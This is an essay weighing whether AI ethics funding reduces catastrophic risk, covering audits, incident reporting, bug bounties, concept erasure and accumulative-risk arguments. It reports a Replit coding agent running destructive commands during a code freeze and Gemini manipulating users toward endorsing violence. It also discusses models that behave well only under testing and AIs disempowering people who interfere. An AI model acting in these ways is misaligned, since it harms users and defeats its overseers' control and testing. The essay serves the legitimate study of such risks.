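Instead of waiting for a random failure, safety testers can measure whether a model is capable of helping with a cyberattack, which may take only a few dozen attempts. They can also search for weaknesses deliberately, as penetration testers do when a company pays them to break into its computers. Such a search can show that a dangerous failure is possible, but if it finds none, the safety testers still don't know how rare such failures are.

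### Learning from incidents

Ethics organisations wanted to record harm that people had already suffered. The Algorithmic Justice League set up the Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH) project to help communities report such harm and seek redress. In *A Call for Centering Focus on People Harmed By AI*, the Rockefeller Foundation describes its support for the project.

The AI Incident Database has a broader scope. Sean McGregor, who now works at AVERI, described it in a 2021 paper as a way to prevent repeated failures. Brundage and colleagues used its 300 most recent entries to check the four kinds of risk they wanted auditors to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The only incidents that didn't fit one of the four either did not involve a frontier system, such as those with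 Waymo's self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm, such as a machine-learning textbook with made-up references.

Some entries could also serve as early warnings. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and the customer lost working data. The loss was far from catastrophic, but an agent that ignores such a ban could do much more damage if it were running part of a power grid. Aviation regulators already treat near misses as early warnings, and SB 53 requires incident reports from the largest AI developers.

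An incident database is least helpful for a disaster with no precedent. Brundage and colleagues point out that many industries accepted strict outside checks only after people had died. The United States, for instance, did not require drugs to be approved before sale until after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Regulators could learn from those deaths, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Even a smaller catastrophe would do terrible harm before regulators could learn from it which warnings mattered.

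### Protecting people who report flaws

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find security flaws. In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League published a report on extending them to harms such as bias, with a case study of a pilot at Twitter. Raji and Buolamwini were among the authors. The MacArthur Foundation's *Bug bounties to expose and prevent algorithmic harms* identifies the league as a foundation grantee.

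The Algorithmic Justice League also criticized existing bounties for paying some contributors nothing and for typically giving companies the right to keep the findings secret. Smith (2022), in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms*, lists better protection for outside researchers and some guarantee of public disclosure among the report's recommendations.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, built on that report to propose protection for people who test generative AI. Leading companies' terms of service banned much of this research, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning. Others chose milder problems to study because they feared the consequences. Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises:

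- **A legal safe harbour:** the company will not take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- **A technical safe harbour:** the company will not suspend their accounts for doing the research. It could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, so that it cannot favour researchers it likes.

Companies were slow to respond. In February 2025 Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered third-party researchers comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties, announced a standard legal safe harbour that AI companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to protect people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour in ways similar to how security researchers are already protected.

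OpenAI's bug bounty policy concerns security, so someone who discovers that a model gives worse medical advice to one group of patients may not qualify. Coefficient Giving similarly gave "AI cybersecurity bug bounties" as an example of a project it might fund. The Algorithmic Justice League had applied the idea of bug bounties to bias, but these two organisations have mostly kept to computer security, where it originated.

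### Whistleblowers and courts

Whistleblower protection is much older than AI ethics, but it became an urgent subject for ethics researchers when Google dismissed Gebru. It matters for frontier models because an auditor may see only what a company chooses to show, and an employee can reveal what is missing. Brundage and colleagues therefore think audits depend partly on strong whistleblower protection.

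SB 53, which Encode co-sponsored, protects whistleblowers at the largest AI developers, but a worker at a small company that sells biased hiring software would probably need to rely on other laws.

Liability law also predates both fields. The Future of Life Institute paid for work on it in 2015, and Coefficient Giving more recently listed the paper *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* as the kind of research it would support. Brundage and colleagues explain that the standard of care for frontier AI is unsettled, so a business that uses it cannot be sure what a court would consider negligent. An independent audit could help the business show that it had been careful. Insurers could also offer better terms to companies that use audited models, which would reward caution before anyone is hurt.

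The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against very large disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is considering a product with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million, a twentieth of the total. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. In ordinary discrimination cases, the victims survive and the company can usually afford to compensate them, though victims may struggle to prove that software was responsible.

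### Which parts transfer?

The legal and institutional parts of these tools transfer best. A rule that gives outsiders access to a model could help both someone testing it for bias and someone testing whether it would help with cyberattacks. The second tester may need deeper access, such as a version of the model without its usual safeguards, but both need a company to grant them access. In December 2025 most outside evaluators still had only the access ordinary users get, according to Brundage and colleagues.

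Both kinds of auditor also need independence. The disputed audit that Pymetrics paid for concerned bias, but the same conflict of interest could arise in audits for dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Some of these lessons come from the collapse of Enron, whose accountants depended heavily on a few large clients.

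A duty to report incidents can cover a wrongful arrest or a stolen model. Legal standing, the right to bring a case, is also useful in both fields because courts can order a company to hand over documents it would never publish. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its model card to pursue remedies. A hospital damaged by an AI-assisted cyberattack might want similar records.

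The tests themselves transfer poorly to catastrophic risk. The photographs of members of parliament used in *Gender Shades* can't show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and few people are expert in both subjects. Buolamwini and Gebru could also name the companies, describe their method in full and share their photographs with other researchers, whereas publishing the questions and answers that revealed a model's knowledge of biological weapons might help someone build one. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, then giving the board a full report and the public a redacted one. The public would then have to trust the auditors, so their independence would matter even more than it did for *Gender Shades*.

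### Who will pay for it?

Tools that serve both fields could be underfunded because each group of donors considers them the other's responsibility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two fields merely divide the work, both can miss some issues. They were writing about research agendas, but donors could make the same mistake. MacArthur and Rockefeller have supported the Algorithmic Justice League's work on reporting harm. Kahn's list of AVERI's funders includes Coefficient Giving and a company that insures AI, but not MacArthur or Rockefeller. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 and was seeking $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. The $13 million is less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

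This is weak evidence of neglect. Kahn's list may be incomplete, and new institutes often fall short of their targets. Catastrophic-risk funders have also supported related work for years. By 2020 Open Philanthropy had funded research on how to gain "high assurance" in advanced AI systems, meaning strong grounds for confidence in them, and the OpenAI Foundation has since made independent testing a priority. These donors clearly consider audits part of their work, but they have shown less interest in making the same rules and institutions address bias as well.

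Governments and companies may build much of this capacity without donors. Large customers could refuse to buy unaudited models, Brundage told Kahn, and insurers and investors could make similar demands. Companies preparing to go public would have another reason to seek audits, since shareholders might sue if an unexamined risk later destroyed the value of their investment. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release, and developers have fixed problems the institutes found.

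But customers and governments may pay only for the checks they want. A police force that buys face-recognition software is not the one at risk of wrongful arrest. Brundage and colleagues compared their four kinds of risk with company policies and with recent rules in California, New York and Europe. The rules already leave gaps:

| Kind of risk | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
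|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Information security | Fully covered | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Social effects, such as dependence on chatbots | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

Information security is the only risk that all of them cover fully, and it protects the companies' own property as well as the public. Discrimination has no category of its own, and the two state laws leave out the social effects of chatbots, the category closest to present harms.

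Most outside testing of frontier models is voluntary, and only a few developers take part. Brundage and colleagues worry that careful companies will bear the cost of audits while careless ones avoid it. They also expect a shortage of good auditors, because the work requires rare skills. Kahn notes that people with those skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing.

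Donors can therefore probably add most by funding work that no customer has a reason to pay for. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, among others, to fund public assessments of how good the audits and auditors are. A company that has bought a favourable audit is unlikely to pay someone to look for faults in that audit. Donors could also fund tests of whether products harm people who never chose to use them, and support auditors who refuse the industry's money.

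## Would funding AI ethics research have reduced catastrophic risk?

More money for AI ethics research would probably have reduced catastrophic risk slightly, but usually by less than the same money could have in AI safety. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, so the comparison depends on examples, arguments and simple arithmetic. A few kinds of ethics work compare much better than the rest, especially if another donor pays most of the cost.

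### Which money, and when?

Suppose that in 2017 Open Philanthropy had taken $10 million out of its AI safety grants and spent it over the next five years on research into fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI. Would the risk of a global catastrophe be lower today? This question leaves out, for now, the benefits to people whom biased software would have misjudged.

The answer depends on which safety grants would have lost the money. If critics are right that the $30 million grant to OpenAI that year sped up a dangerous technology, redirecting a third of it might have reduced the risk even if the ethics research had achieved nothing. But taking $10 million from the few people then working on alignment could have done serious damage. A sensible funder would have cut its least promising safety grants first, so ethics research would only have needed to reduce risk more than those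 grants did.

The effect would also depend on when the funding began. Research that started in 2017 would have had nine years to influence methods and laws by 2026. In 2026, Coefficient Giving is shorter of staff time than of money, so an ethics grant might displace only the safety project that staff could have assessed in the same hours.

### Removing gender from a model's representations

Language software represents each word as a long list of numbers learned from human writing. The list for "nurse" may therefore contain traces of an association with women, which could affect a program that screens job applicants. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for removing such traces.

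They began by training a linear classifier, a simple program that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to guess whether a word leans male or female. They then subtracted from each word the part that the classifier relied on. If x is the word's list and w is the list of weights, the new list is:

x′ = x − ((w · x) ÷ (w · w)) × w

For example, if x is (3, 4) and w is (1, 1), x′ is (−0.5, 0.5). Its weighted sum is 0, as it is for every other word, so the classifier can no longer tell the words apart. A new classifier may still do so using other traces, so the process has to continue until none can.

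After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. But a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still got 85% right.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treated the problem as a game between a program that erases gender and one that tries to recover it. *LEACE* (2023) then gave an exact formula for the erasure. Its main theorem is that linear classifiers can do no better than guess a word's group if and only if every group has the same average vector. Suppose the vectors for male-leaning words average (2, 5) and those for an equal number of female-leaning words average (−2, 5). The formula moves both averages to (0, 5) while changing the vectors as little as possible.

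*LEACE* used the formula for both fairness and interpretability. It reduced gender bias in BERT, an older language model, and erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models to find out how much those models relied on it. Two of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, one of the laboratories from which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected their safety papers. A technique that researchers had tested mainly on gender bias had become a tool for studying how AI systems work.

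Safety researchers could use the same tool on more dangerous behaviour. If they suspected that a model behaved well only during tests, they could try to erase its internal signs of being tested and see what it did. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, includes the formula among methods for making models forget things, and a developer might want a model to forget how to make a pathogen. But the neural network's 85% suggests that a model may still be able to use information that seems to have been erased.

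It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to fairness research. Ravfogel and colleagues mentioned other uses from the start, such as hiding a text's topic from a program that judges its formality, so language researchers might have developed the method anyway. The example shows that spillover happens, but an extra $10 million might not have produced much more of it.

### Impossible objectives

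*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) is a more philosophical example. It argues that an AI system making high-stakes decisions about people should not have an objective that ranks every possible outcome. Peter Eckersley meant this to apply to software that assesses defendants or allocates doctors' time, as well as to much more powerful systems. Open Philanthropy had supported his work at the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

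He relied mainly on population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. One of its theorems shows that four plausible principles contradict each other. The numbers here are only illustrative:

1. Start with 1,000 people who have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The principle is that a change like this does not make the world worse.
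2. Replace this population with an equally large one in which everyone is at level 2. The principle is that equality at a slightly higher level than the worst-off had is at least as good, if there are enough badly-off people.
3. Raise everyone to level 3. This is better, because every life has improved.
4. Compare the result with the original 1,000 people. The principle is that their excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

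The first three steps make the final population better than the original, but the fourth makes the original at least as good as the final one, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four principles.

Eckersley proposed making the AI uncertain about the ranking. Every possible ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the chances of breaking each one must add up to at least 100%. At least one principle therefore has, by the AI's estimate, a 25% or higher chance of being broken. For a contradiction with n steps, the minimum is 1/n.

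Eckersley also conjectured, but did not prove, that a powerful AI with an open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower people who might interfere if it were certain of that objective, but would usually tolerate them if it were uncertain. This resembles the result of *The Off-Switch Game*, in which uncertainty gives a robot a reason to let a human decide.

Fairness research has its own impossibility theorems. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It will wrongly flag 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). No tool can make all three measures equal across groups unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or it never flags anyone wrongly.

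Such results could have led someone to doubt fixed objectives, but Eckersley gave them only one sentence. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation also helped pay for his paper. The paper is therefore better evidence that a catastrophic-risk funder could find useful ideas outside the usual safety organisations than that the funder missed such ideas by not funding fairness research.

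### Earlier laws and a larger coalition

Philanthropists have sometimes reduced catastrophic risk through politics. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on its nuclear weapons. The task force's report impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads, according to Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser used this example only to show how much policy work can achieve, not as a model for AI.

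The Nunn–Lugar programme paid for work on the weapons themselves. A law on face recognition or bail algorithms in 2018 would have covered systems that posed little catastrophic risk, so supporters of the political route have to argue that it would have helped indirectly. Regulators might have hired technical staff and learned to demand documents from AI companies before the most capable models arrived. Civil-rights groups might also have been more willing to support later safety bills, as parents and musicians were when they joined Encode's coalition.

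Allies matter most when a vote is close. Suppose a law would cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 1,000, and support from ethics groups would raise its chance of passing from 30% to 40%. On average, their support would then cut the risk by one in 10,000. Their support would achieve nothing if the law were certain to fail, and it would do harm if it drove away more votes than it attracted.

Muehlhauser's own judgements offer little support for this route. In 2020 he listed AI governance work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, whatever its authors' motives. The list included research on the reliability of deep learning and on the supply of computer chips, but apparently no study of discrimination. His doubts about tighter regulation also count against this route.

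Since then, prospects have improved for work on some present harms and worsened for work on others. The British and American governments have distanced their AI institutes from work on bias, and the EU has postponed its rules for systems that decide who gets a loan. Work on manipulation, however, has attracted funding, and a regulator needs the results. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a $500,000 grant to the safety organisation FAR.AI for tests that the EU's AI Office could use to enforce its standards.

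An earlier FAR.AI test found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly to do so. Google then developed its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. Ethics researchers also study manipulation, and these tests apply to the kind of models safety researchers worry about. Such testing avoids the main weakness of the political route, which is that a law on present harms may cover the wrong systems.

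### Can smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

In the technical and political arguments, ethics research is an indirect way to prevent a disaster caused by very capable AI. Another argument is that present harms could themselves contribute to such a disaster.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing AI could be a "risk factor", meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is a standard example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. If AI recommendation systems spread false claims about vaccines, for instance, fewer people might cooperate with the response to a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which they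 also count as an existential catastrophe.

They estimated no probabilities, and they largely set aside the ways AI could reduce the same risks. To illustrate what an estimate would need, suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe global shock this century, and that the chance of it causing permanent collapse is 1% if institutions are healthy but 3% if AI has weakened them. The overall risk is 0.1% with healthy institutions and 0.3% with weakened ones. Research that prevented a tenth of the damage to institutions would cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. That would be a large benefit, but every number in the calculation is a guess.

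In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasted a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer recover from an event it might once have survived.

Her main scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets collapse and riots spread. Governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

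One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. This interconnection makes it plausible that a collapse could spread worldwide, but not that the survivors could never rebuild. She also accepts that researchers still lack good ways to calculate how smaller risks combine, and proposes computer simulations as a next step.

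Even if she is right, her argument favours some kinds of ethics research over others. She notes that not every social risk could lead to an existential catastrophe. In her scenario, discrimination appears only briefly, as unfair profiling, while cyberattacks, distrust and unemployment cause most of the damage. A funder persuaded by her argument would have more reason to support research on manipulation or surveillance than audits of face classifiers.

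Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or their privacy tend to organise, vote and protest, and this could slow or reverse the decline. Jedlička overstates the point slightly, since Kasirzadeh's scenario allows for temporary recoveries, but that scenario does contain very little effective resistance.

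His criticism could weaken or strengthen the case for funding ethics research. If people would resist harmful AI anyway, extra research would add less. But audits can expose harms that people would not otherwise know to resist. Jedlička also warns that AI could provoke serious social conflict before any technical catastrophe occurs, so more resistance would not necessarily make the world safer.

The accumulative view has gained attention among people who study catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a section on accumulative risks, including the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power and mass unemployment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a gradual loss of control in which automation leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. Both describe how a catastrophe could build up slowly, but neither lists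 discrimination as a separate path to one.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply the idea of accumulative risk to chatbots. A chatbot might repeatedly reassure someone that their friends cannot be trusted, without giving any single answer that a safety test would reject. Li and colleagues want researchers to follow users over time, because testing individual answers would miss the pattern. They do not claim that such harms are as severe as existential threats, and they point out that long use can also help people. Studies of AI companions, for instance, have found short-term reductions in loneliness. The paper therefore supports studying accumulation more than it supports the claim that accumulation will end in catastrophe.

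### Why the effect may have been small

Ideas can take years to move between the fields. Researchers were trying to remove gender from word representations in 2016, four years before *Null It Out* and seven before its successor tested parts of speech in large models. A funder who expects powerful AI within a few years may not have that much time. Roytburg and Miller found that the two groups seldom write papers together, and they describe engineers' objection that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to act on. Researchers can still use the other field's published methods without writing papers together, as happened with the gender research, but they may find broader social criticism harder to use.

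Other funders also paid for much of the ethics research. The National Science Foundation and several large foundations were already supporting the field by 2021, so some of an extra $10 million might have gone to projects that would have happened anyway. Some effective altruists argue that academia contributes a lot to AI safety in total because so many academics work on related subjects such as transparency, bias and robustness. Even if they are right, a large total does not mean that an additional grant would achieve much, and it could mean that donors can leave this work to universities.

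Finally, funding ethics research would have taken money from safety grants that might have done more good. A project that looks for deception from the start has an obvious advantage over fairness research that later proves useful for finding it, unless safety researchers have overlooked a promising approach or have more money than they can use well.

### A break-even calculation

A funder who cares only about reducing catastrophic risk should pay the full cost of an AI ethics project only if each dollar spent on it would reduce that risk more than a dollar spent on AI safety work.

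If others share the cost, the funder can accept a lower value of s, the units of good produced by each dollar of research. Suppose others pay 80% of a project's cost, but the project would not happen unless the funder paid the remaining 20%. Each dollar from the funder then makes five dollars of research possible and produces 5s units of good. If s is more than 0.2, that exceeds the one unit the same dollar would produce in safety work.

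The project might also have gone ahead without the funder. If the funder pays a share f of the cost, and the chance that the project would have happened anyway is q, the condition is:

s > f ÷ (1 − q)

| Funder's share of the cost | Chance the project would happen anyway | s must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 80% | 1 |
| 20% | 90% | 2 |

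Sharing costs therefore helps only if the funder's contribution makes a difference. A project that already has 80% of the money it needs may well find the rest elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that the other donors would not otherwise have used their 80% to reduce catastrophic risk. If they would have spent it on equally useful ethics research, each dollar from the funder adds work worth 5s units but displaces work worth 4s. The net gain is s, so s must again exceed 1. A catastrophic-risk funder gains most from sharing costs when its partners would otherwise have funded something unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as an arts programme.

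Benefits to people today can change the answer. Suppose a dollar of ethics work also does b units of good for them, where the funder values each unit as much as a unit of s. If the project would not otherwise happen, the condition becomes s + b > f. A project with s = 0.1 and b = 0.5 totals 0.6, so it meets the condition only if the funder pays less than 60% of the cost.

Safety work can also have present benefits, such as making chatbots less likely to encourage delusions. If these benefits were worth 0.3 units per dollar, an ethics project would need a total of 1.3 units per dollar to justify its full cost. If a dollar of malaria medicine did 2 units of good, the project would need a total of 2.

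The value of s can also rise without any improvement in ethics research. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, and total safety spending has grown at the same rate, an extra dollar of safety work now does about a sixth as much good as it did in 2024. An ethics project with s = 0.1 in 2024 would then have s = 0.6 in 2026. The 2026 figure would be lower if safety work has become more valuable as AI has become more capable.

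### Which ethics research comes closest to passing?

Tests for manipulation probably come closest to reducing catastrophic risk. They deal with a harm that ethics researchers already study, apply directly to the most capable models, and can give regulators something to enforce. A catastrophic-risk funder might reasonably fund some of them in full. But safety organisations have begun this work, so an ethics group would have to add something new, such as studying which users are easiest to manipulate.

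Methods for finding or removing information inside a model also have a good chance of reducing catastrophic risk, particularly if their developers test them on large language models as well as on gender. Audits and incident-reporting systems that cover both present harms and dangerous capabilities do too. A funder could keep its costs low by paying only for the extra tests in a project that another donor already supports.

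The case for funding long-term studies of chatbot users and research on surveillance or the concentration of power depends more on the accumulative argument. Someone who finds Kasirzadeh's scenario plausible might give this work a high value of s, while someone who expects society to adapt would not. Such studies could help settle the disagreement by measuring whether harms grow, fade or reinforce each other, so a funder unsure of the answer has some reason to pay for a few.

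Using established methods to audit one more hiring product for bias would probably do little to reduce catastrophic risk. Such an audit could be cheap and help many applicants, but it would rarely teach anyone much about controlling advanced AI. Unless it led to broader rules or a better method, a funder would have to justify it almost entirely by its present benefits.
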